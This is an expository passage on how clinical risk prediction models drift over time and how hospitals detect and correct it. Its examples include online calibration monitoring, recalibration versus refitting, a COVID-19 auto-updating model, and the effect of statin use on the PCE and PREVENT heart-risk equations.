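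*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis by Davis, compares these results with a parallel study of death within 30 days of admission. The team built those models on 2006 admissions and tested them up to 2013. As with kidney injury, discrimination was steady, overprediction grew as the outcome became rarer, and the regression models drifted more than the machine learning models. The neural network's calibration stayed mostly stable.

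Among the regressions, only ridge regression drifted about as little as the random forest. Ridge regression pulls all the weights towards zero but uses the same kind of equation as ordinary logistic regression, so the flexibility of machine learning can't be the whole explanation. Davis found that the random forest, the neural network and the ridge regression were all less sensitive to changes in case mix. This makes sense for the ridge model, because smaller weights make predictions rise less when patients become older and sicker.

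Other studies don't support generalizing the thesis's conclusion that regression models need checking and updating more often than machine learning models. In British heart surgery, Dong and colleagues found that a retrained regression model was the only one without a clear decline in calibration. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, published in 2024, followed machine learning models at two hospitals. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models but not for the kidney injury model. How often a model needs checking and updating probably depends at least as much on the predicted outcome and the hospital as on the algorithm.

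Davis and colleagues also argued that hospitals should update a model when its performance drops quickly, not only at yearly or twice-yearly intervals. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes how the VA recalibrates its model of inpatient deaths every year to account for changes in diagnosis, coding, treatment and outcomes. Yearly updates are reasonable for that model because the VA uses it as a shared standard to compare about 140 hospitals. For a model that informs decisions about individual patients, a yearly schedule could leave a serious error in place for months.

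### Detecting drift one patient at a time

In 2020 the group published a system that compares predictions with outcomes as they become available and alerts a hospital's IT staff when calibration worsens. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) presented it as a replacement for updating models on fixed schedules, which research had found inefficient and sometimes harmful. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) explains how the parts fit together.

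The system keeps a running calibration curve, which converts each prediction p into q, the risk that recent patients with that prediction turned out to have. In its simplest form the curve is the regression behind the calibration slope, with an intercept a and a slope b:

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

An analyst could estimate both coefficients in one go from a year of data. The Vanderbilt system instead adjusts them after every patient, using a method called online stochastic gradient descent. Once the hospital knows the outcome y (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), each coefficient moves a little in the direction that would have brought q closer to y:

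new a = a − η × (q − y)

new b = b − η × (q − y) × logit(p)

Here η is the step size. Suppose η is 0.01, the curve still shows perfect calibration, and a patient has a predicted risk of 10%. If the patient avoids the outcome, a falls by 0.001. If the outcome occurs, a rises by 0.009. If one in ten such patients has the outcome, nine falls cancel one rise and the curve stays where it is. If only one in twenty does, a falls by an average of 0.0005 per patient, and the curve gradually shifts to show that the model overestimates risk.

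Choosing the step size involves the same compromise as choosing the forgetting factor in Bayesian updating. Davis and colleagues use Adam, a refinement that adjusts the step for each coefficient according to the size and consistency of recent corrections.

Next, the system calculates each patient's calibration error, the gap between p and q, and feeds these errors in sequence to an algorithm called Adwin (adaptive windowing). Adwin keeps a window of past errors that grows while it detects no change. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part and compares their average errors. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and discards the older part. Davis and colleagues use a one-sided version, which raises an alert only when errors have grown.

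The system detected drift accurately in the group's simulations and in case studies. The patients left in the window after an alert become the data for the update. In the simulations, most of these patients came from after the drift began, but some came from before it, so an update based on them would correct slightly too little.

How long detection takes depends on the size of the change. Write n₀ and n₁ for the numbers of patients in the older and newer parts of the window, n for their total, σ² for the variance of the errors, and δ for the tolerated rate of false alarms. A common version of Adwin signals a change when the two averages differ by more than

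ε = √(2σ²L / m) + 2L / (3m), where L = ln(2n / δ) and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 earlier patients with an average calibration error of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of 2 points, and sets δ at 0.05. If the average error jumps to 3 points, the alert comes after about 580 more patients, or two weeks at 40 admissions a day. If it rises only to 2 points, the alert comes after about 1,400 patients, or five weeks. The real delay would be longer because the calibration curve takes time to move and a 30-day outcome takes 30 days to observe.

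Adwin has a mathematical guarantee on false alarms, but it applies only when the errors are independent of each other. Errors measured against a moving curve depend on one another because each patient affects the curve used for the next. A hospital would therefore have to check the false alarm rate on its own past data.

### False alarms in newer tests of detectors

Another way to look for drift is to compare the predictors of recent patients with those of earlier ones, which avoids the wait for outcomes. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) measured how often four detectors of this general type raise false alarms when they run continuously. The population stability index, which compares two sets of data category by category, gave frequent false alarms in small batches but improved substantially in batches of more than about 200 records. The other three, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov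 test, were more reliable with little data, but their results fluctuated at every batch size.

Much of the difficulty comes from repeated testing. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, a hospital that runs one test a day at the usual 5% significance level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the 2026 study, this reduced false alarms but often caused the detectors to miss real changes.

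A sound prognostic model can stay calibrated when only the case mix shifts, so even a correct alarm about a change in the predictors may not indicate a change in calibration. Monitoring the predictors also cannot detect a fall in baseline risk, because such a fall does not change them. For a fixed prognostic model, checks on the predictors can therefore supplement checks against outcomes but cannot replace them.

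Detectors that do use outcomes also need a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that no single fixed threshold performs best while data are drifting. A sensitive threshold helps catch real changes but causes false alarms when conditions are stable. The article is about machine learning in general, where the aim is usually to keep a model's error rate low. In a hospital, the harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A false alarm takes little of an analyst's time if it only prompts a look at a calibration plot, but it can make predictions worse if it automatically refits the model.

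### From a new intercept to a new model

After an alert, an analyst can update the model in the same ways as the heart surgery models, by changing the intercept, changing the intercept and slope, refitting the weights, or adding predictors. Each option after the first can correct errors that the previous one cannot, but needs more data.

Coefficients for the first three updates have been published for Eurolung1, a European model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. In *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied it to 1,085 patients who had lung cancer surgery at a Beijing hospital in 2018 and 2019. The differences here reflect a change of location rather than temporal drift, but the updates are calculated the same way.

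The table shows the intercept and five of the eight weights. The last two rows give the resulting risk for a 65-year-old man who has no other illnesses and whose predicted lung function after surgery is 70% of normal.

| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age, per year | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
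| Male sex | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | 0.906 |
| Lung function, per percentage point | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.020 | −0.028 |
| Open surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| Risk with keyhole surgery | 20.9% | 12.1% | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Risk with open surgery | 30.3% | 18.5% | 23.1% | 5.8% |

Only 8.4% of the Beijing patients had a complication, and the original model predicted too many. The new intercept is lower by 0.654, which roughly halves every patient's odds. In the third column, all the weights are about 1.34 times their original size because the original predictions were too close together. Compared with the first update, the second raises high risks and lowers low ones.

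The refitted model's intercept, −1.914, is higher than the original model's, although the refitted model predicts fewer complications. The intercept is the log-odds of a complication for a patient whose predictors are all zero, here a newborn girl with no lung function. Because the other weights have also changed, comparing the two intercepts shows nothing about baseline risk.

The three updates agree closely for keyhole surgery but not for open surgery, because the refitted model reverses the effect of open surgery. Open surgery multiplies the odds of a complication by 1.6 in the original model and by 0.4 in the refitted one. Opening the chest is unlikely to protect patients in Beijing against complications. Only 25 of the 1,085 patients had open surgery, and at the average complication rate about two of them would have had a complication. The weight for kidney disease, which increased tenfold,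 is based on five patients.

The standard error of an intercept is roughly 1 / √[n × r × (1 − r)], where r is the complication rate. With 1,085 patients it is 0.11, so the shift of −0.654 is far larger than chance would produce. With 25 patients it is 0.72, so the refitted weight of −0.917 for open surgery is compatible with anything from strong protection to the modest harm in the original model.

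Refitting also improved discrimination only slightly, raising the AUC from 0.694 to 0.703. All three updated models passed a statistical test of calibration. But Huang and colleagues measured performance on the same patients they had used for the updates. This favours the refitted model, because it could most easily fit chance patterns in those patients.

The definition of the outcome also mattered. Fluid around the lung was common at the Beijing hospital but did not count as a complication under the European definition. When Huang and colleagues counted it, cases rose from 91 to 185, and none of the original regression models was well calibrated. If a hospital changed its definition without telling its analysts, a drift detector would correctly flag an error, but an automatic update would then adjust the model to a different outcome, so someone needs to find out why calibration changed before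 deciding how to correct it.

### Choosing the smallest sufficient update

In the doctoral dissertation *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis (2019) developed a test for choosing between updates. The test draws repeated random samples from the recent data, applies each candidate update to each sample, and scores the new predictions on patients who were not in that sample. This avoids the advantage that the refitted lung surgery model had. The test then selects the simplest update whose accuracy is statistically no worse than the best one's. It needs only predictions and outcomes, so it works for random forests as well as regressions.

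In simulations the group published the same year, the test usually chose no update when nothing had changed, a new intercept when the outcome had become more or less common, and refitting when the effects of predictors had changed. With small amounts of real VA data, it sometimes chose a simpler update than the one that proved best for later patients. The test is cautious because, in a small sample, a real improvement from refitting is hard to distinguish from chance.

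A hospital may not need a test to choose an update. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared simple rules, such as always recalibrating, with an older selection method called the closed testing procedure. Every strategy did better than not updating the model. Recalibration performed best when updates were frequent and used only the latest data, and its results changed little with the length of the data window. Neither the closed testing procedure nor constant refitting ever beat it, and both often needed much more data to do as well.

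The closed procedure's choice of update depended heavily on how much data it had. According to *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, with one quarter of data the procedure left the model unchanged 12 times out of 24 and refitted it five times. With two quarters it never refitted the model, and with four quarters it refitted it five times. This irregular pattern suggests that chance influenced some of the choices.

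These results favour recalibrating by default and refitting only when there is plenty of data and evidence that particular weights are wrong. They don't show that recalibration is always enough. For example, it could not have corrected the individual EuroSCORE weights that changed.

### A COVID-19 model that updates itself

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) tested these methods during the COVID-19 pandemic, when conditions changed faster than they had in the VA hospitals. They used records of 34,912 patients with COVID-19 at 12 hospitals of Northwell Health, a hospital group in the New York area. They built three models on 7,346 patients from the first wave, in March and April 2020. The models were the group's own calculator, NOCOS, a standard logistic regression, and XGBoost. Each predicted whether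 a patient would survive for 28 days, using a handful of measurements at admission such as age and blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function.

Mortality within 28 days fell from 23% in the first wave to 11% among the 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. Levy and colleagues measured calibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between predicted and observed risk along a smooth calibration curve. The ICI for NOCOS was 0.047 in first-wave patients at a hospital left out of model building and 0.119 in the later patients. An average error of 12 percentage points is very large when only 11% of patients die. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.772 to 0.758.

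Levy and colleagues then replayed the two years in order, using a program to monitor and correct each model. The program measured the ICI in a window of the latest 2,000 patients, moving the window forward 500 patients at a time. Whenever the ICI exceeded 0.03, the program updated the model using the patients in the window. The team repeated this with different kinds of update.

| Update | NOCOS: ICI | NOCOS: AUROC | XGBoost: ICI | XGBoost: AUROC |
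|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 | 0.109 | 0.762 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.753 | 0.015 | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.755 | 0.016 | 0.759 |
| All weights or trees | 0.014 | 0.749 | 0.015 | 0.749 |
| Predictors chosen afresh | 0.019 | 0.758 | 0.017 | 0.736 |

Updating only the intercept achieved more than 90% of the best improvement for NOCOS, and no other update did better for XGBoost. Retraining XGBoost with newly chosen predictors lowered its AUROC from 0.762 to 0.736, probably because 2,000 patients, of whom about 200 died, are too few to rebuild such a model well. Levy and colleagues chose to update the intercept and slope for NOCOS and only the intercept for XGBoost. They also tried Bayesian updating, the gradual method from the heart surgery studies, on the logistic regression. This gave an ICI of 0.024, slightly worse than the 0.015 from recalibrating the intercept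 and slope.

Without updates, XGBoost was almost as badly calibrated as the two regressions. In the VA studies, the machine learning models stayed better calibrated than regression, but the outcome there became rarer over many years. The choice of algorithm seems to offer little protection against miscalibration when the death rate halves within months.

Updating also made the models more useful for decisions. Levy and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for an intervention and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly. Without updates, the models had negative net benefit over a wide range of decision thresholds, so doctors who relied on them could have done worse than by not intervening at all. After updating, net benefit was generally positive. This was a practical concern because Northwell's triage and palliative care teams had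 used the original calculator extensively.

The team tried different window sizes and chose 2,000 patients as a compromise between speed and precision. When a change is abrupt, patients who arrived after it make up a quarter of the window at the first step and half at the second, so the measured error is at first lower than the real one. Northwell admitted an average of 36 eligible patients a day over the two years, so 500 patients took about two weeks to arrive and 2,000 about eight.

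### Waiting for outcomes

The 28 days of follow-up add to this delay. Levy and colleagues had the program use each patient's data only after the outcome would have been available, so the average patient in the window had entered hospital about eight weeks before an update. They found that leaving out this wait, as the comparison of updating strategies had done, made the results look better than a hospital could achieve.

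For some models, the outcome is known soon after the prediction. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, from 2026, simulated different retraining schedules for a model that predicts at triage whether a child will need a hospital bed. Staff learn the answer within hours, so weekly retraining is possible. In the simulation, weekly retraining worked well without a drift detector. The average calibration error was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for a model that never changed. The calibration intercept was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 for the fixed model, so the odds of admission were about 38% higher than the fixed model predicted.

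*Online Probability Recalibration for Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, examines a model that predicts hospital deaths among intensive care patients. It makes the realistic assumption that outcomes arrive late and that the hospital can use data from only a limited number of recent patients whose outcomes it knows. The thesis leaves the underlying model as it was in 2014 and corrects only the probabilities it produces. This approach suits a small dataset because it requires estimating few new parameters.

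No detector can quickly find drift in a model of ten-year risk. A hospital could monitor deaths in the first year as an early sign, but these would not show the effect of a treatment that prevents deaths in the eighth year. Jenkins and colleagues want health services to act sooner after observing drift, but this would shorten only the part of the delay that comes after the outcomes are known.

### Ten years of automatic updates in VA surgery

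The longest evaluation of the Vanderbilt system so far is the 2025 study by Davis and colleagues. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then ran the detector and the update test on about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The update test's options, which did not include refitting the model, were to keep the current model, correct the intercept, recalibrate the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible calibration curve.

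In ten years the system updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. A yearly schedule would have updated each model ten times. Four of the twelve updates came in 2014, right after training. These may have corrected errors the models had from the start, since the pneumonia model already predicted about 8% too many cases in the 2013 patients held out for testing.

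Calibration stayed stable for mortality and pneumonia, but the accuracy of yes-or-no classification did not recover. For readmission, both returned to their original level or better, but the model became less sensitive, meaning it flagged a smaller share of the patients who were later readmitted. This happened because the team kept the same cut-off, classing anyone with a predicted risk above 8.8% as high risk. As the actual readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, the original model increasingly overpredicted risk, so more patients exceeded the cut-off, including more of those who would be readmitted. Recalibration lowered the predictions and moved many patients back below it. A hospital that recalibrates a model should therefore reconsider its cut-off at the same time, or the number of patients who get extra care will change unintentionally.

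Another four updates came in 2020, two for readmission and two for pneumonia. Outcome rates were unusual early in the pandemic, and the system probably adjusted the models to those months and then had to adjust them again. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model elsewhere whose alerts rose by 43% in the same period, before staff temporarily switched it off. An adaptive window makes a temporary change harder to handle because it discards data on earlier patients, whom future patients may soon resemble again. No statistical test can show at the time whether a change will last, or whether fewer patients had the outcome because risk fell or because staff acted on the model's warnings. Hospital staff may know the reason, which is an argument for having a person approve each update.

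The study mainly aimed to find out whether updates affect groups of patients differently. In the original pneumonia model, calibration worsened for men but stayed stable for women. Updating improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations and so largely determined the correction. The gap in classification accuracy between women and men grew in all three original models. Updating brought this gap back to near its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for mortality and made no difference for pneumonia.

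Running a separate detector for each group would help, but detection would be slow for small groups. Women had only 9% of the operations, so if a detector needs 580 patients to find an error, it would take about eleven times as long to collect data on 580 women as on 580 patients of either sex.

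## The American heart risk equations: what widespread statin use did to the predictions

Every update in the veterans' hospitals was meant to make predictions match recent patients' outcomes again. That aim can be wrong when doctors use a model to decide who should start a preventive drug, because many of the recent patients took the drug. American doctors face this problem with statins, which lower LDL cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attack and stroke.

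### Two generations of equations

*2013 ACC/AHA Cardiovascular Risk Assessment Guideline* (Goff et al., 2013) introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE). For people without known cardiovascular disease, the equations estimate the ten-year risk of a first atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD) event, which means a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. There are separate equations for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. A 55-year-old non-smoker without diabetes, with total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, HDL cholesterol of 50 mg/dL and untreated systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg, has a predicted risk of 2.1% as a white woman and 6.1% as a Black man. Guidelines recommended a statin at a predicted risk of 7.5% or higher, which about a third of Americans aged 40 to 79 had.

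The data came from five long-running research cohorts, including the Framingham studies. Goff's group had rejected older scores partly because their populations were out of date, but it needed people with at least 12 years of follow-up. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health Care System* dates the cohorts from the late 1960s to the early 1990s and describes models of this kind as coming from the "prestatin era".

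By the 2010s the PCE predicted far too many events. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues followed 559,241 Californians from 2009 to 2019 in *Evaluation and Comparison of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*. The PCE predicted 1.8 to 2.2 times as many events as occurred, an O:E ratio of roughly 0.5.

The American Heart Association introduced a replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, describe how they built it and tested it on another 3.3 million people.

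| | PCE | PREVENT (base model) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Five cohorts, late 1960s to early 1990s | 25 data sets, 1992–2017, 3.3 million people |
| Ages | 40–79 | 30–79 |
| Inputs to both | Age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, blood pressure treatment, diabetes, smoking | The same |
| Other inputs | Race | Body mass index, kidney function, statin use |

A fuller version of PREVENT adds a urine test for kidney damage, a measure of long-term blood sugar and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. Average follow-up was only 4.8 years, but Khan and colleagues used age as the model's time scale, which let them estimate ten-year risk by combining data from people followed for shorter periods at successive ages. This reduces the need to wait for ten-year data.

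In Zhou and colleagues' data, PREVENT and the PCE ranked people equally well overall (c-statistic 0.741 for both), but PREVENT's predictions were much closer to the number of events. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) also found that PREVENT had better calibration in national survey data, as well as better discrimination. *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found an average predicted risk of 4.6% with PREVENT, compared with 9.0% with the PCE in the same American adults.

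Statins can account for only part of this difference. *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* reports that, in earlier research, greater statin use, more procedures to open blocked arteries and more complete recording of outcomes could not fully explain the PCE's overprediction. Baseline risk may also have fallen for other reasons, as it did in England. A model used to decide whether to prescribe a statin needs to reflect those other reasons, but it should not subtract the statin's benefit from the predicted risk.

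### Risk under current care and risk without treatment

Imagine a group of people who would each have a 10% risk of a heart attack over ten years without a certain drug. The drug cuts the risk by a quarter, to 7.5%. If 20% of the group take it, the average risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 7.5% = 9.5%

If use rises to 60%, the average falls to

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 7.5% = 8.5%

These averages are the risk under current care, the probability of the outcome given the treatments that similar patients usually go on to receive. The risk without treatment, the probability of the outcome if the patient did not receive the treatment under consideration, is 10% throughout. With R₀ for the risk without treatment, u for the share of patients who take the drug and r for the proportion by which it cuts risk:

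risk under current care = R₀ × (1 − u × r)

If a hospital fitted a model to these people when 20% took the drug, the model would predict a risk of 9.5%. Ten years later the O:E ratio would be 8.5/9.5, or 0.89, and a drift detector would correctly signal overprediction. Recalibration would lower the prediction to 8.5%.

If a guideline recommends the drug at a risk of 9% or higher, the old model would have led to treatment, but the recalibrated one, which predicts 8.5%, does not. A patient who stays off the drug because of the new prediction actually has a risk of 10%. The doctor would also underestimate the drug's benefit, expecting it to take a quarter off 8.5%, or 2.1 percentage points, when it would lower this patient's risk by 2.5 points. An ordinary validation would not reveal the error, because the model is perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole.

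Doctors rarely treat all risk groups equally, which makes the problem worse. If they give the drug to 10% of people with an untreated risk of 6% and to 80% of people with an untreated risk of 20%, the risks under current care are 5.9% and 16%. Predictions based on current care then understate untreated risk by four points in the people who need the drug most, but are nearly right for those who hardly need it.

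This can even reverse the ranking of patients. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of death from pneumonia whose developers hoped to identify low-risk patients for treatment at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because they had survived with intensive hospital treatment. Sending such patients home would have deprived them of that treatment.

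Risk under current care is still the right quantity for estimating how many heart attacks a health service should plan for, and it can help a patient who wants to know what is likely to happen. EuroSCORE, a surgical score, raises a different problem. It is used in deciding whether to operate, which requires comparing the likely outcomes with and without surgery. But it comes entirely from patients who had surgery, so it estimates the risk of dying after an operation and, as van Geloven and colleagues point out, contains no information about what would happen without one.

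### Why a "statin: no" box does not solve the problem

Doctors using PREVENT enter whether a patient takes a statin, but the equations are based on whether people were taking one when follow-up began. People who were not could start a month later, and any heart attacks the drug then prevented would lower the predicted risk for people recorded as untreated.

Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, distinguish three kinds of predicted risk. The first ignores treatment. The second is the risk if the patient does not start treatment now but may start later, and the third is the risk if the patient never starts. They argue that the third should guide a decision about starting the drug, while most existing models estimate one of the others. They call treatment that begins during follow-up "treatment drop-in".

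Using treatment as an input causes another difficulty, because doctors prescribe drugs to people they are worried about. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from the New Zealand PREDICT equations for five-year cardiovascular risk. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure medicine, the predicted risk is 11%. If the same woman is entered as not taking the medicine, it is 8%. The difference probably arises because women on treatment had a history of high blood pressure that the model did not include, and that history raised both their chance of treatment and their risk. Stopping the medicine is therefore unlikely to lower her risk.

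Excluding treated patients does not help much, because the people who remain are those whom doctors chose not to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues call such problems "causal blind spots". A model can predict outcomes accurately for the patients it describes and still be wrong about what would happen if doctors treated them differently.

### Testing both models by statin use

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models' predictions with outcomes in people who did and did not take statins. The study used records from Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health plan that also runs hospitals and pharmacies. It covered 193,885 members aged 40 to 75 who had a cholesterol test in 2013. None had cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and none had filled a statin prescription in the previous two years.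 Over ten years of follow-up, 6,528 of them had an ASCVD event.

Almost half of the patients (48.8%) collected at least one statin prescription during follow-up. Only 11.3% of this group had enough tablets to cover more than 80% of the time. The two models discriminated almost equally well, with c-statistics of 0.725 for the PCE and 0.723 for PREVENT. Calibration depended heavily on which patients Lee and colleagues examined. Each cell in the table gives the average predicted risk, followed by the share of people who had an event.

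| Model and predicted risk | Everyone | No statin | Any statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT, under 5% | 2.3% → 2.0% | 1.9% → 2.2% | 2.9% → 1.6% |
| PREVENT, 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% → 5.2% | 6.1% → 9.2% | 6.1% → 3.8% |
| PREVENT, 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% → 8.1% | 8.6% → 13.5% | 8.6% → 6.1% |
| PREVENT, 10% or more | 12.0% → 11.6% | 12.1% → 17.5% | 12.0% → 9.3% |
| PCE, under 5% | 2.1% → 1.5% | 1.8% → 1.7% | 2.6% → 1.3% |
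| PCE, 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% → 3.6% | 6.1% → 6.2% | 6.2% → 2.3% |
| PCE, 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% → 4.5% | 8.6% → 8.3% | 8.7% → 3.0% |
| PCE, 10% or more | 16.8% → 8.0% | 17.0% → 13.3% | 16.7% → 6.0% |

(For people with a PREVENT risk of 5% to 7.5% who took no statin, the article prints an observed risk of 8.2%, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 8.6% to 9.9%. The numbers of events imply about 9.2%.)

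PREVENT fitted the whole population well, but the PCE predicted nearly twice as many events as occurred. Among people who never took a statin, PREVENT predicted too few events in every risk category, while the PCE was close except at the highest risks. The fuller version of PREVENT underestimated risk in these people even more than the base model. People who took statins more than 80% of the time had far fewer events than any of the models predicted.

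Lee and colleagues conclude that the PCE estimates a patient's risk without a statin more accurately than PREVENT does, and that relying on PREVENT alone could leave some high-risk people untreated. They note that the equations were developed without fully accounting for statin use during follow-up.

### Are people who never took statins a fair comparison?

The study did not assign statins at random. Doctors may have prescribed them to people with a worrying family history or a scan showing calcium in the coronary arteries, neither of which is in the base models. The people left without statins would then have been healthier than their predictions implied, and PREVENT would underestimate risk by more than it appears to. But people who refuse statins may also skip other medicines and check-ups, which would raise their risk of a heart attack for reasons unrelated to statins. Lee and colleagues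 acknowledge that the groups probably differed, but their data cannot show which effect was larger.

Their definition of the groups creates a more serious problem. A person counted as a statin user after collecting one prescription before an event or the end of follow-up. Someone who had a heart attack in the second year had at most two years to qualify, while someone who stayed well had ten. People with early heart attacks therefore tended to fall into the "no statin" group. Van Geloven and colleagues warn about this error, which is called immortal time bias because statin users had to remain free of an event until their first prescription.

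The bias alone could produce a wider gap in event rates between statin users and non-users than the one Lee and colleagues observed. Judging from the published rates and event counts, about 73% of people with a PREVENT risk of 7.5% to 10% took a statin at some point. Suppose that statins had no effect, that everyone in this category had the same 8.1% risk, and that people started statins at a steady rate over the ten years. About 16% of the people classed as never having taken a statin would then have an event, compared with 5% of statin users. The actual figures were 13.5% and 6.1%. If everyone who took a statin had instead started within the first year, the bias would be small, and about 9% of people without statins would have an event.

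Statins alone also cannot explain a gap this wide. In that category, users had 55% fewer events than non-users, although most users took statins for only part of the time.

The results for everyone together are a better check because they do not depend on dividing people by later treatment. Among people with a PCE risk of 7.5% to 10%, 4.5% had an event. If all of them had taken a statin for the full ten years, and it had cut their risk by a quarter, their risk without it would have been 4.5% / 0.75 = 6.0%, but the PCE predicted 8.7%. Statins would have had to cut risk across the whole category by 48% for that prediction to be right. The PCE therefore probably overestimates even the risk without treatment, and its good fit among non-users may be partly due to two errors that happen to offset each other.

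The same calculation supports a milder version of the criticism of PREVENT. In the 7.5% to 10% category, PREVENT probably underestimates risk without a statin by about one percentage point, rather than the five suggested by comparing its prediction with events in non-users. It predicted a risk of 8.6%, and 8.1% of people had an event. If 73% took a statin throughout and it cut their risk by a quarter, the untreated risk would be 8.1% / (1 − 0.73 × 0.25) = 9.9%. Most users took one for only part of the time, so 9% to 10% is more plausible. The figure would be somewhat higher if the people at greatest risk were the ones who took statins.

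### Estimating risk without treatment

Sperrin and colleagues discuss several ways to estimate risk without treatment. One is to use data from before the treatment existed, but the model then misses every other change in health and care since, which is more or less what happened with the PCE. Another is to use very short follow-up, which leaves little time for treatment to start, but extending a short-term risk to ten years requires strong assumptions. A third is to correct for the drug's effect using results from randomized trials, as in the rough calculation above. This assumes the drug works as well in ordinary practice as in the trials.

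A developer with detailed records can instead use each person's data only up to the day they start a statin, which statisticians call censoring. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) explains that simple censoring assumes that starting the drug is unrelated to a person's risk. This is rarely true, because people often start a statin after their cholesterol or blood pressure has risen.

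Weighting can correct for this. For example, a study might follow 100 people whose cholesterol rises and 100 whose cholesterol stays steady. Without a statin, 16% of the first group and 6% of the second would have a heart attack, an average of 11%. But 75 people in the first group and 20 in the second start a statin. The 25 and 80 people who stay untreated have an average risk of 8.4%, which is too low because most of the high-risk group has started treatment. The analysis therefore weights each untreated person by 1 divided by their probability of staying untreated. Each of the 25 then counts as 4 people and each of the 80 as 1.25, which brings the average back to 11%.

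Developers can't use the later cholesterol value as a predictor because a doctor won't know it when making a prediction. Adjusting for it would also hide some of the benefit of statins, which work partly by lowering cholesterol.

A marginal structural model uses weights but keeps the treated people in the data. In the version that Sperrin and colleagues propose, the analyst records treatment at each visit as A₀, A₁ and so on, with 1 for treated and 0 for untreated, and calculates a weight for each person:

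weight = product over all visits of P(A_k | earlier treatment, first-visit predictors) / P(A_k | earlier treatment, all predictors up to that visit)

People whose treatment was surprising in view of their later health get more weight. In the weighted data, changes in health after the first visit no longer determine who gets treated. The analyst then fits

logit P(Y = 1) = β0 + β_X × X₀ + β_A0 × A₀ + β_A1 × A₁ + …

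where X₀ stands for the predictors at the first visit. Setting every A to 0 gives the risk without treatment, now or later. Setting them all to 1 gives the risk with continuous treatment, so a doctor can show a patient both numbers.

Sperrin and colleagues tested this on simulated patients. In one scenario, half the patients were on treatment at each of two visits, and treatment at each visit halved the odds of the outcome. With a treatment threshold of 40%, the marginal structural model selected 29.2% of patients for treatment. A model that ignored treatment selected 2.9%, one fitted only to people untreated at the first visit selected 14.9%, and one that used first-visit treatment as a predictor selected 15.1%. The differences between models were large because treatment was common and effective. The simulated records also contained everything that influenced both treatment and outcome,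 so the test shows how well the method works when its main assumption is true.

That assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. If doctors prescribe statins because of a family history that nobody entered in the records, weighting cannot correct for it. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of staying untreated. If doctors treat everyone with a certain condition, no untreated patients remain to represent that group, and if they treat 99 in 100, each untreated patient gets a weight of 100. The model for the probability of treatment must also be correct. Routine records make this harder, because sicker people see doctors and have measurements taken more often.

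*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) applied weighting to an American cohort, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA). The unweighted model generally underestimated risk for people who stayed off statins, and the weighted model was better calibrated for them. In an ordinary validation, the unweighted model did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.710 against 0.708. When the analysis adjusted the validation to represent a population without statins, the weighted model did better under all three methods used. Those methods should also have given similar estimates of each model's accuracy, but the estimates differed by more than chance would readily explain. The paper concludes that at least one of the models behind the adjustments may have been wrong. Predictions of risk without treatment are therefore harder to verify than predictions of risk under current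 care, which anyone can compare with recorded outcomes.

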